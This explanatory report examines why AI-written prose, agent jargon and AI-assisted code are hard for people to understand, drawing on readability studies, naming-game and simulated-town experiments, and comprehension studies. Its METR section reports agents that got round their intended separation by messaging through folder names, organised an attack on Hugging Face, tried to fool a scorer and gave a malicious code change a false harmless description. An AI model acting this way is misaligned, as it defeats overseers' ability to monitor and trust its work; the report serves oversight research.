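In August 2026 Vicki Boykis, who writes the technology newsletter Normcore Tech, noticed that she could still read code but could no longer make sense of the titles and descriptions that programmers attach to code changes. As she explains in *Write for people* (2026), AI now generates more and more of the explanations around code. She considers "Bumped dependencies" a good description because everyone knows it means that somebody updated the packages a project relies on. Her bad example describes the same job as "a scheduled dependency refresh as part of ongoing maintenance practices" and continues for another sentence.

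Other readers find AI's prose too compressed. In The Closing Window's *Opus 4.7 is Terse* (2026), a regular user of Claude reports that a new version was so brief that it was harder to follow on complex work. The computer scientist Yuntian Deng, interviewed in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, describes "Claudish", a nickname for the dense English of Claude Code and other coding agents. It relies on expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing", which come from technical fields that many readers don't know.

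These complaints have some basis. Current models often use kinds of dense phrasing that readers found hard in earlier experiments, and they use some of these more than people do. It is less clear why they write this way or how much it reduces readers' understanding.

### Six kinds of difficult phrasing

The most detailed evidence comes from Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (This is Thomas Clark, not the Clark of the tangram game.) They looked for features that psychologists had already linked to difficulty in reading:

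| Feature | Example from a model | Why it takes effort |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequence | "verified red against the original" | People read a word more slowly if they could not predict it |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
| Verb made from a noun | "calendar it" | The reader may take the word for a noun and have to start again |
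| Inanimate subject with a verb that normally needs a living one | "`is_file()` swallows that and returns False" | Readers use what is alive as a clue to who is doing what |
| Clause with a dropped "that" | "the job you hate" | The object comes before its verb, and no word marks where the clause begins |
| Long dependency | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | The reader has to remember "guitar" for eight words before reaching "teaches" |

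In the first example, from a coding session, Claude Opus 5 wrote that every test "was verified red against the original". Programmers call a failing test red. Opus 5 presumably meant that it had run its new tests on the old code and they had failed, as they should if they detect the bug. A reader who doesn't know this might think the tests are failing now.

Clark and colleagues measured rarity in two ways. They counted pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a large collection of human text, and they used a simple statistical model to estimate the probability of each word *w* given the two words before it, *u* and *v*. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ *P*(*w* | *u*, *v*), so a word with a one in eight chance has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a one in a thousand chance has about 10. In reading experiments, people slow down roughly in proportion to surprisal.

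Stacked nouns are hard to understand because English does not show how to group them. In the old newspaper headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim", the squad could be helping someone who was bitten by a dog or helping a dog bite someone.

Dependencies are the grammatical links between words, such as the one between a verb and its subject. They tend to be longer in longer sentences, so the researchers sorted sentences into five groups by length and weighted each group by its share of Wikipedia. Two models can then differ on this measure only if they arrange words differently in sentences of similar length. The researchers left out sentences of more than 30 words, so the measure misses any difficulty those cause.

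### Chats, coding sessions and essays

The study covered 14 models. Nine were among the strongest available or close to it: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families.

Twelve of the models each had ten conversations on everyday topics, such as whether to rent or buy a home, for a total of 120 chats. The nine stronger models also looked for bugs in five real GitHub projects and fixed the bugs they were confident about, in 45 coding sessions. All 14 models wrote ten essays for each of seven school assignments, or 980 essays.

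An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the user in the chats and coding sessions. In the coding sessions it played the project's owner, who knew what the project was for but not how every part worked. It asked about particular fixes and questioned changes that looked risky, so the replies reasonably resemble what a reviewer reads. Clark and colleagues analysed only the last message in each turn, after removing code blocks and replacing every identifier with a placeholder. Their results therefore cover the prose around names like `active_accounts`, but not the names themselves.

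### Comparing the models with people

The human comparison texts were film and television subtitles for chat and posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, for coding. For essays, they were 2,934 highly marked essays by American school students on the same seven assignments. These comparisons can show whether models write differently from people only if the people were doing something similar.

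All nine stronger models used more inanimate subjects and more rare word sequences than people did. In conversation, most of them also used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more clauses with a dropped "that".

The first of these results comes from the essays alone. In chat and coding, the researchers did not count inanimate subjects in the human text, and they could not score that text for rarity because they had used it as the standard for what was rare. The closest human comparison for these two features is therefore with schoolchildren, some as young as 11 or 12, and adults writing for other adults may well use more unusual wording than children do. The subtitles are not a close match for chat either. Characters in films speak in short lines, so almost any written explanation would probably contain more stacked nouns.

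### Translating the sentences into Japanese and back

The second comparison avoids the problem of matching topics. The researchers used a translation model to turn each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which produced a paraphrase with roughly the same content. If a feature becomes less common after the round trip, the AI model could have said the same thing using that feature less often. This comparison can't show what a person would have written.

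Nearly all the stronger models used more rare word sequences than the paraphrases did, in chat, coding and essays. The same was largely true of verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects and clauses with a dropped "that". The models used fewer clauses with "that" left in, so they seem to tend to drop the word when it is optional. They also used more stacked nouns and long dependencies than the paraphrases did in chat and coding, but not generally in essays.

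The differences were smaller overall in essays. Clark and colleagues suggest that a long exchange may lead a model to compress its writing, whereas each essay answered a single prompt. The kind of writing may also matter, since models are trained on many plain school essays.

Sentences written by small models differed much less from their paraphrases, except for those by Olmo Think. It has only 7 billion parameters, but its gaps were as large as those of the strongest commercial models. Olmo comes in three versions that share a base model. The base version has only learned to predict text, the Instruct version has also learned to follow instructions, and the Think version reasons at length before it answers. The gap in rare wording grew from base to Instruct and again from Instruct to Think.

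The same procedure changed one version of Olmo very little and another a lot. This difference helps answer the main objection to the method, that translation flattens any style, because flattening alone can't easily explain it. Translation programs do replace unusual wording with common wording and remove much of what is distinctive about an author, as the researchers acknowledge. Even a good novelist's sentences would lose rare word pairs if they were translated into Japanese and back.

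The Olmo result also has weaknesses. The base version could not hold a conversation, so it wrote only essays, where the differences were smallest. The other models were told to be natural and engaged in casual conversation, but because of a technical problem Olmo Think never received that instruction. The result for "that" is also uncertain, because the translation model may tend to add the word, which would make every other model seem to leave it out.

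### From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, after the researchers had collected the other large models' chats and coding sessions. They put it through the same procedure two days later, and it scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons across the features and settings. In eight of these, the 95% intervals for the two models did not overlap. The comparisons aren't independent, because the researchers measured several features in the same ten chats and five coding sessions per model.

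The change matches what Anthropic says about the model. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* that Anthropic described communication as a concern for users of Opus 5. One early tester said that "verbose, hard-to-follow output" had been the biggest frustration with leading models and that Opus 5.5 had fixed it. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) that its next release also writes more clearly than the previous generation. These statements come from the seller and testers it chose to quote, so the counts by Clark and colleagues are better evidence.

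*AI Tells* (2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, compared AI-written articles on 9,974 topics with human articles from before ChatGPT. Opus 5.5's word frequencies differed from the human ones by 19% less than Opus 5's did, while GPT-6 Astra's differed by 8% more than GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Graphite also had Opus 5 score a sample of the articles for "mannered prose", which uses metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do. Astra's score was about 1.2 times the human one, and Opus 5.5's was 1.6 times. So a model's word choice can be less like people's than its predecessor's was, and the model can still write more plainly than a competing one.

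Graphite also found 2,548 words and phrases that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people did, only 4% fewer than for Opus 5. "This matters", for instance, was 116 times as common as in human articles. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also starts from the hypothesis that models repeat stock phrases more than people do. Such repetition is compatible with the finding that models' wording is rare, because a model can keep repeating a phrase that people hardly ever use. For example, Opus 5 used its odd wording about red tests four times in one conversation.

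Clark and colleagues start from the widespread impression that AI's prose has recently become harder to understand. Their study can't confirm this because it includes no earlier Claude or GPT models. They compared only one commercial model with its direct predecessor, and the newer model's prose was easier to read.

### Rewards for being right and brief

Models learn from human writing, but Clark and colleagues suggest that they come to write like this because of post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Companies used to rely heavily on people's ratings of answers, and raters tended to favour long ones. More recently, companies have also trained models on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check, rewarding the right answer whether or not anybody could follow the explanation. A model can also take in only so much text at once, which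 encourages brevity. The features that make the prose difficult often save words, as when "bites" replaces "causes an issue".

They tested part of this idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its task was to turn a structured description of an event into a sentence. Given the event "mail", with "he" as the sender, "a book" as the thing sent and "the kids" as the recipients, it could write "He mailed the kids a book" or "He mailed a book to the kids". Both are correct, but the second is one token longer. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The reward for a sentence *y* was

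*R* = *c* × *f* − *λ*|*y*|

where *c* is 1 if the sentence correctly describes the event and 0 if it doesn't, *f* is 1 or 0 depending on whether it has the right format, |*y*| is its length in tokens, and *λ* is the penalty for each token. The model wrote 16 sentences for each event, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. When all 16 were correct, only their length could separate them.

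In half the runs, a second penalty, with weight *β*, discouraged the model from departing from its original habits. The two penalties pull against each other, and in theory they settle at

log(*P*ₛ/*P*ₗ) = log(*P*ₛ/*P*ₗ before training) + *λ*Δ/*β*

where *P*ₛ and *P*ₗ are the probabilities of the short and long forms, and Δ is the number of tokens that the short form saves. With the largest length penalty, *λ* = 0.1, and with *β* = 0.04, saving one token adds 2.5 to the logarithm. This multiplies the odds of the short form by about 12, so a model that had chosen each form half the time would now choose the short one about 92% of the time. Without the second penalty there is no such balance, and the preference can keep growing for as long as training continues.

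The runs went much as the theory predicts. With both penalties, the model's preference for short forms grew gradually as *λ* rose. With the length penalty alone, even the smallest value of *λ* made it choose the short form almost every time. With neither penalty, its preference for the short form ended anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the run.

The researchers then tested choices that had not been part of the training:

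| Short form | Long form | Did the length penalty favour the short form? |
|---|---|---|
| **In training** | | |
| the book the professor wrote | the book that the professor wrote | Yes |
| knew the answer was wrong | knew that the answer was wrong | Yes |
| gave his wife a gift | gave a gift to his wife | Yes |
| **Not in training, but also about "that"** | | |
| was sure the door was locked | was sure that the door was locked | Yes |
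| spoke slowly so we could follow | spoke slowly so that we could follow | Yes |
| **Not in training, and unrelated** | | |
| the old house's roof | the roof of the old house | Only without the second penalty |
| ate all the cookies | ate all of the cookies | No, but the model already nearly always chose it |
| left early to catch the train | left early in order to catch the train | No |
| a falling branch hit it | it was hit by a falling branch | No |

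The model had not learned a general rule to be brief, but it had learned to drop "that" in new places, even though nobody had told it to write densely or pointed out which words were optional.

### Does this explain the commercial models?

The experiment shows that a penalty on length can change a model's grammar, but it does less to explain the prose that people complain about. Every short form in the table is ordinary English, and the model was unusual only in nearly always choosing them. People use both short and long forms, and they are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. The researchers did not report that training produced stacked nouns, nouns used as verbs, such as "calendar", or descriptions of functions that "swallow" things.

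Some of those features don't obviously save words either. In one chat Claude Fable 5 wrote, "The whole conversation is eating its own tail," when "We're going in circles" would have been shorter. Such phrases look more like an attempt to be vivid, and people who rate answers may have liked them. In a personal blog post, *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, cmart (2026) doubts this explanation, because authors have long had every reason to use whatever style readers like, and they did not end up writing like Claude. The blogger thinks the style must be at least partly Anthropic's choice, because GPT-5 writes more normally. But Clark and colleagues found dense phrasing in models from several companies, so a decision at Anthropic can't be the whole cause.

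The two Opus models are also evidence against a simple trade-off between brevity and clarity. The researchers ended a coding session early if the model's messages to the user totalled about 8,000 tokens. This happened in only three sessions, all with Opus 5, which used more of the difficult features than Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, the newer model tends to finish the same task with fewer tokens. Much of that saving could be in reasoning and code that users never read, but Opus 5.5 evidently did not need more text to do the work in plainer prose.

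Prose can be both padded and dense. Boykis's example of bad prose contains very little information, yet it includes the phrase "patch-level version bumps". A reader has to untangle the nouns to learn that the phrase just means small updates.

Clark and colleagues could not observe a company training a commercial model, and they present their account as a hypothesis with a proof of concept. The Physics arXiv Blog (2026), in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*, states the cause more firmly. Its subtitle says that companies increasingly train leading models "to be right and brief, not to be understood". The growing gap across the three versions of Olmo suggests that post-training matters. But each stage of that training changes several things, so the gap doesn't show that pressure for brevity is responsible. The example of Opus 5.5 suggests that a company can reduce the effects,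 whatever the cause.

### What happens when somebody reads it

Clark and colleagues did not test any of this text on readers. They inferred its difficulty from earlier experiments on sentences that AI had not written, and some of the features may cause little trouble. They note that clauses like "the job you hate" are easier when they are of a common type and describe something that is not alive. This example meets both conditions, so few readers will stumble over it. A direct test would give some people the original messages and others a careful plain version, and compare how well the two groups understood what they read.

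Practice should help with some of the features. Deng says that people who become familiar with Claudish can understand it immediately and begin to use it themselves. Deng now describes things as "byte-identical". The vocabulary is often precise, and it comes from more technical fields than any one person is likely to know. A reviewer who works with the same agent every day could learn it, but an investigator who opens the record after something has gone wrong may not have had that practice. The Physics arXiv Blog also points out that familiarity can't remove the limits of working memory. When two words that depend on each other are far apart, even a practised reader has to remember the first until they reach the second.

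Readers can misread a sentence without slowing down. Someone who stops at "verified red" has at least noticed a problem and can ask the agent what it means. But an agent might also report that it "removed the inactive account deletion check". This could mean that it removed a switched-off check on account deletion, or that it removed the check that runs before the system deletes inactive accounts. All the words are familiar, so a reviewer who settles on the first, harmless meaning has no reason to reread the sentence.

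## Do AI agents working together develop terms that outsiders misread?

Groups of AI agents do develop their own terms, and people outside the group have misread at least one. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages, many of which mentioned PHASEONE. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators thought this was a phase of one of the agents' projects and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. But nobody seems to have shown that a term coined among agents has misled someone reading code or a report.

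### How a group settles on a word without a leader

Two people playing a picture game can agree on a name because each hears everything the other says. In a larger group, most members miss most of the conversations. The naming game is a simple model of how such a group can still end up with one word. In the standard version, every simulated agent keeps a list of names for the same object, and all the lists start empty. The game then repeats these steps:

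1. The computer picks a speaker and a listener at random.
2. The speaker picks a name from its list at random, or makes one up if the list is empty.
3. If the name is new to the listener, the listener adds it to its list.
4. If the listener already has the name, both agents delete every other name from their lists.

Here is a short game with four agents:

| Meeting | Speaker and listener | Name | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list |
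|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | hook | hook | hook | empty | empty |
| 2 | C to D | claw | hook | hook | claw | claw |
| 3 | B to C | hook | hook | hook | claw, hook | claw |
| 4 | A to C | hook | hook | hook | hook | claw |
| 5 | C to D | hook | hook | hook | hook | claw, hook |
| 6 | B to D | hook | hook | hook | hook | hook |

"Hook" won by luck. If D had spoken to C at the fourth meeting, C would have kept "claw" and the two names would have been tied. But once a name is ahead, more listeners recognise it, and each time one does, the speaker and listener both drop its rivals from their lists. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2006) found that the switch to a single name becomes more abrupt as the population grows, as Baronchelli (2026) recalls in a paper of the same title.

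People behave similarly. In 2015 Centola and Baronchelli paired people, asked both to name a face, and rewarded them when their names matched. One name spread to the whole group when anyone could be paired with anyone, but different names could survive in different parts of the group when people could be paired only with certain others. Two teams of agents that rarely exchange messages might also end up with different words for the same thing.

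Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models meet in pairs and try to pick the same name from a list, with no leader and no view of the whole group. In the university's announcement, *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, Quadir reports that the models formed shared conventions through interaction alone. A small group that stuck to another name could also get the rest to adopt it. Baronchelli also points out that a group could come to favour certain names even though its members had no such preference individually. So asking one model what it would call something may not reveal what a group of its copies will call it.

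These experiments show that models can agree on a word without a leader. They don't show that an outsider would misunderstand it, because the names had no meaning outside the game. The researchers also gave the models a reason to agree, so the experiments didn't test whether agents would coin terms unprompted.

### Eight simulated towns

A study published in September 2026 is more informative about that. Emergence, a New York company that develops AI agents, runs simulated towns called Emergence World. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) says the agents hold jobs, accumulate memories, earn and spend a currency, vote, and can amend the town's constitution. TIC's en la Web's *Lo que Emergence World 2 enseña sobre agentes de IA* (2026), a post on a Spanish technology blog, says the study ran for 16 days in eight towns of ten agents each. Nobody told the agents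 to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

The blog also gives the share of messages that human observers could not understand:

| Model in the town | Messages observers could not understand |
|---|---|
| Gemini | up to about 55% |
| GPT | about 50% |
| Claude | more than 40% |
| DeepSeek | about 20% |
| Qwen | under 5% |
| Mistral | under 5% |

A town run by Grok did not last half the experiment.

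These figures depend on who the observers were and what they counted as understanding. If the observers were reporting their own confusion, the figures leave out messages they misread without noticing. The figures also cover more than newly coined terms. Baronchelli explains that some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and others used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. An observer could fail to understand a terse message even if every word had its ordinary meaning.

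New terms spread much as names do between tangram players. One agent introduced an expression, others adopted it, and they soon used it without explaining it. The agents also used some expressions as patterns for making new ones.

### "Cold hands" and "the ledger remembers"

In one town, agents called independent reviewers "cold hands". *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) quotes an agent from Anthropic describing "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". This presumably means that three independent reviewers examined the paper and it became more honest after each review. The quotation doesn't show which agent coined the term.

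The phrase makes some sense in hindsight. Reading something cold means reading it without preparation, and a hand can be a worker, so a cold hand could be a reviewer who comes to the work fresh, though this derivation is a guess. Someone who met the sentence without an explanation would probably realise they didn't understand it, as most readers would with `acct_f2`. A shorter remark, such as "cold hands checked it", could be more misleading, because a reader might think the reviewers were unfriendly or didn't care.

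"The ledger remembers" is easier to misread. According to SmarterArticles, an agent running on a Mistral model first used the phrase to warn its colleagues. It meant that the town records what agents do, that others will consult the record, and that reputations build up over time. Baronchelli gives it a darker meaning, that past actions will count against you. Another agent understood the phrase at once and passed it on. Agents then used it about 5,000 times, until it became more a set formula than a statement.

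The phrase was a warning about reputation, but an outsider could easily take it for a remark about payments, because a ledger is normally a record of money and these agents had a currency. Someone searching the messages for agents pressuring each other might then skip it.

The phrase came from a Mistral agent, yet observers said they could follow more than 95% of the messages in the Mistral town. If both accounts are right, agents can produce a term that outsiders misunderstand even when nearly all their messages seem easy to follow. The share of messages that observers can't follow is therefore a poor guide to how often people would be misled.

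### Did mixed groups do this less?

Downes reports that agents adopted less slang and jargon in towns that mixed different models. This is plausible, because copies of one model may already understand each other's shorthand, as they did in some of the picture games, while different models may have to explain theirs.

But the evidence is thin. TIC's en la Web names seven models, so if each had its own town, only one of the eight towns was mixed. Baronchelli notes that Emergence ran each town once. The share of messages containing jargon also varied widely among the single-model towns, from under 5% to about 55%, so a mixed town might have had little jargon simply because some of its agents ran on models that use little.

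To find out, researchers would have to run several mixed groups and several single-model groups using the same models. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for studying how communication develops in populations of agents, which may make such experiments easier.

### Messages written as folder names

The message board that METR investigated is a better-documented case. The agents were attempting cybersecurity tasks, and most were copies of one OpenAI research model. They could create folders in a shared store of software packages, and other agents could see the folders' names, so they wrote their messages as folder names. (Hundreds of them later used the board to organise an attack on the company Hugging Face.) The first message was:

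`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

| Part | What it meant |
|---|---|
| `zz` | This folder name is a message |
| `HELP` | The agent wants help |
| `PHASEONE` | The program it had to attack, `PhaseOneDecompresserFuzzer` |
| `ARV010841` | The bug it had to use |
| `NO_CONSUMER` | No other part of the code uses what the bug produces, so the bug seems useless |
| `SEEK_IDEA` | Does anyone have a suggestion? |

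The agents' usual tool listed folders in reverse alphabetical order, so the `zz`, which looks like code, had the practical purpose of putting a folder first. METR suggests the agent may have got the idea from a folder that happened to be called `zzhacked`.

METR notes that this message seems hard to understand on its own, yet agents often understood such messages immediately. They may have shared context because they were the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. But they still sometimes confused each other. One agent reported that it accidentally posted under another's name because of "handle confusion", and some raised false alarms and had to apologise.

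The investigators traced how one convention spread. On the evening of 9 July, an agent made a folder as its mailbox and announced it, but nobody put a message there. About five hours later a different agent, 23619E, found the main list of messages too long and apparently thought of the same solution independently. It made a folder called `zzINBOX23619E` and asked others to reply inside it. A few minutes later it looked for agent 23619B's inbox to send a message there, but that inbox didn't exist yet.

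Agent 23619B used the new inbox about five hours later. Another agent then made its own inbox, and seven minutes later yet another inspected it and decided to follow "this new convention". That agent's inbox eventually held 124 items. In the naming game, agents learn only from their current partner, whereas any agent on the board could copy a habit from a public record.

### Ordinary words with special meanings

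Some of the board's terms were ordinary English words. The right-hand column gives ways that an outsider might plausibly misread them, but nobody has recorded people doing so:

| Term | What the agents meant | How an outsider might misread it |
|---|---|---|
| poisoned | An agent had already seen the answer to its task by a forbidden route | Somebody had corrupted the agent's data |
| causal | The scorer would check how an agent had obtained its answer | Something had caused an effect |
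| owner | The agent in charge of a shared resource | The person or company it belonged to |
| HOLD | Other agents should leave something alone for now | Work had stopped |
| the board | The agents using the message board | A committee with official authority |

"Poisoned" is especially risky because security engineers already use it. Poisoning a cache means planting false data in it, and these agents were writing in a cache, so an engineer who read that an agent was poisoned could wrongly assume the familiar meaning.

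The agents called the scorer "causal" because they believed it would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not set up any such check. A reader who knew what the agents meant by "causal" could therefore still be misled about how the scorer worked.

The agents' wording also sometimes suggested more care than they had taken. One agent announced a risky plan and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, but waited only about 40 seconds. When nobody replied, it noted that there had been no veto and proceeded. An overseer who read only that note could think others had considered the plan and accepted it. Another agent said it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation, although it seems to have trusted the signature without checking it. The words in these messages are easy to understand, but a reader who doesn't know how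 the agents used them could misjudge what happened.

### How investigators read the board

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and, by the end, about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and private reasoning. Most of the records were far too long for a person to read in full.

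They relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search this material, at a cost of roughly $400,000. They also traced messages to the agents that had written and read them, which gave them context the messages lacked, such as what the writer had been doing just before and how the reader responded. On their last visit they could trace almost any message to its author, which made them more confident that each name usually referred to one consistent agent.

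Their mistake of reading PHASEONE as a project phase was easy to make without context, because the agents did talk about phases, teams and deadlines. The agent that wrote the first message had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. A second agent with the same task then took a similar name and handed out work to hundreds of others. Someone who took PHASEONE for a phase would see a project with a schedule and miss that an agent was giving orders.

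The investigators had sent OpenAI more than one draft of their report before they learned this. They were experts looking for this kind of detail with plenty of AI help, so a reviewer with only an hour could presumably make the same mistake. The case also shows that people can correct such misreadings if they have enough of the record. A reader with only the messages would have had much less evidence, like the overhearers who joined the tangram game late.

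The AI agents' analysis also needed checking. METR says these agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The original messages were also hard to interpret, so the investigators had to trust the agents to a substantial extent.

### Is it a secret language?

The known examples of terms that agents developed are English words and phrases, some with new meanings. Baronchelli points out that the Emergence study does not show agents inventing an entirely new language or deliberately hiding their conversations. The board's agents did aim to fool an automated scorer, but their abbreviations had practical uses, and METR could work many of them out. Some headlines went much further than the evidence, including Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) and Tech Times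 UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026).

Satya Nitta, a co-founder and the executive chair of Emergence, makes a narrower claim, which SmarterArticles reports as "observability is not the same thing as understandability". An overseer can have every message and still not know what the agents mean. Emergence works on keeping agents within bounds, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem, but METR's experience supports Nitta's point, because the investigators could read PHASEONE in full and still misunderstood it.

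Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London, read the Emergence transcripts and compared them to *Finnegans Wake* and Flann O'Brien. He saw a mixture of "poetic language, technical language and standard metaphor". Readers usually notice when they can't follow writing like *Finnegans Wake*, so the most surreal messages may be the least likely to mislead. Northeastern Global News' *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026) emphasises familiar words used in unfamiliar ways, which people are more likely to misread.

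Baronchelli finds it unsurprising that agents develop such terms. When agents meet repeatedly, remember earlier exchanges and have to coordinate, shared expressions save them from explaining everything again. Human groups do the same. In *Neuralese in plain English* (2026), Baronchelli distinguishes these terms from neuralese, which is AI communication that people cannot read at all. When agents give ordinary words new meanings, overseers have to look at what the agents do as well as what they write.

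These two views are compatible. The terms are jargon that outsiders can often work out, but this can take a lot of evidence and time. The practical disagreement is about how often overseers will have both. The investigators could read the agents' private reasoning and ask OpenAI's researchers questions. Someone who sees only the final exchange between two agents will have to guess more.

### Have any of these terms reached people's work?

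The Emergence agents and the agents on the message board mostly wrote for each other, so we can't tell from either case how often their terms would appear in work written for people. The agents also didn't always write in shorthand. When one submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face, it attached a harmless-sounding description that could mislead a human reader because it was false, not because its words were unfamiliar.

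Odd terms do appear in the reports that models write for people. In *晕…这年头还有说人话的AI不* (roughly, "Does any AI still talk like a human?"), an October article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, Jay (2026) complains about Claude's summaries of its coding work, which included Chinese phrases meaning "ledger 15/15 all green" and "single leg misfired". One user thought the second was just a literal translation of "one leg is dead", because programmers sometimes call parallel or backup routes legs. The first shares the word "ledger" with the Emergence phrase, but nothing else connects the two. Models could have learned such expressions in training without any group of agents coining them.

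In a closer case, from METR's investigation, one analysis agent described the malicious code change and the investigators asked another to review its account. The second agent replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the agent responsible had approval from the board. METR's report explains that "the board" meant the other agents on the message board. The investigators knew this, so the term didn't mislead them, but someone who read only the second agent's reply could have thought that a person had authorised the change.

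## Do the people who review AI-written code understand it?

In some experiments, people understood code less well when AI had helped write it than when they had written it all themselves. Other experiments found no loss of understanding, and none so far has shown that the names or wording in AI's code are the reason.

Suppose a reviewer approves two lines of code that send renewal notices to `active_accounts`, and customers who have been idle for six years start receiving them. She may have missed the problem because she didn't write the code, so she never had to decide which accounts to include. She may have had forty changes to approve that day and skimmed this one. Or she may have read the lines carefully and assumed that "active" had its usual meaning.

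Reviewers can fail to understand AI-written code because a name or phrase misleads them, because they didn't write the code, or because they have too much to read. Only the first is a failure of shared convention, in which the writer and the reader use a word differently. The other two can prevent understanding even when every name is perfect and a human colleague wrote the code. Most studies of AI-written code don't separate these causes.

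### Questions about code they had just produced

Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, in *More Code, Less Understanding?* (2026), studied 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each of the 69 did two programming tasks, such as adding features to the game Snake or writing tests for a program that manages films. They could use any AI tools for one task and none for the other, and had up to 75 minutes for each.

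After each task, OpenAI's model o1 wrote questions about the code the participant had just produced. The researchers discarded 120 of the 1,170 questions as trivial or meaningless. Participants had 20 minutes to answer, and could look at their code but not use AI or search the web.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, out of 100 (median) | 84 | 35 |
| Correct answers, everyone (median) | 87.5% | 100% |
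| Correct answers, undergraduates (average) | 82% | 85% |
| Correct answers, master's students (average) | 62% | 75% |
| Correct answers after writing a set of tests from scratch (average) | 55% | 93% |

The odds of a correct answer with AI were 0.58 times the odds without it (95% interval 0.38 to 0.91). On average, this meant about 6 percentage points fewer correct answers. The medians make the loss look larger because each person had only about eight valid questions per task, so one wrong answer lowers a perfect score to 87.5%.

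The loss of understanding was greatest on the task where AI helped most, which was writing the set of tests. People who used AI completed 90% of that task on average, compared with 46% for those who didn't, but they could explain much less of what they had produced.

Some questions were about where in the code something happened, and others were open questions about how the program worked or why the participant had written it that way. The loss was statistically significant for the open questions (odds ratio 0.45, interval 0.23 to 0.88) but not for the others (odds ratio 0.61, interval 0.34 to 1.08). The intervals overlap widely, so the difference could be chance, and these results don't establish that people mainly lose track of the reasons behind the code.

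For one question, participants had to say which approach they had used to compare two dates and why they had chosen it. Someone who let Copilot choose may never have had a reason, however clear the names in the code were. The researchers say they measured how familiar people were with their code rather than how readable it was.

The professionals and researchers had a similar odds ratio of 0.55 when analysed separately. But there were only 22 of them, and the interval ran from 0.17 to 1.79, so they may have lost a lot of understanding or none. Programs written with AI were usually longer, but length did not significantly predict whether people answered correctly.

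### Code they had never seen

A reviewer usually hasn't worked on the code. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) included this situation as one of three conditions. The 35 participants, who ranged from students to professional developers, wrote one short Java function by themselves and another with an AI chat. For a third, they only read a description of what the function should do. The functions removed the last line break from a text, turned a percentage into a grade, and calculated an invoice, and the researchers varied which function went with which condition.

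The researchers then planted mistakes in the code, such as a plus changed to a minus, and asked participants to find them. The participants had not known this test was coming.

| | Wrote it alone | Wrote it with AI | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per mistake found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Marks placed on code that was correct | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

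Using AI made people slower to find mistakes, but never having seen the code slowed them much more. Memory explains part of this. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the mistakes they found in functions they had written alone, and for 34% of those they found in functions they had written with AI.

The comparison doesn't show whether AI-written code is harder for a stranger to read than human-written code. The unseen function sometimes came from a human-written library and sometimes from a model, and the researchers did not compare the two. The planted mistakes changed what the code did but not its names, so accurate names could help people notice that something was wrong. Misleading names would make mistakes harder to notice, but the experiment did not test this.

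In interviews, eight participants said the AI's code was not what they had expected, because it used functions they didn't know or was too complex or detailed. This resembles a clash of conventions, but most of the eight were relative beginners, who might have had the same trouble with an experienced colleague's code.

### When an agent does most of the writing

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their files. Others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

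The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on twelve questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Half of the questions tested memory. For instance, users had to recall which functions were in the code after it was no longer on the screen. Reviewers don't need to remember this because they can look at the code.

The other questions showed participants a piece of their code. The agent's users were worse at saying what the code was for, but not clearly worse at predicting how the website would behave if the code were changed. The names in the agent's code may be part of the reason, but we can't tell, because the students who had written their own code would have known its purpose whatever the names were.

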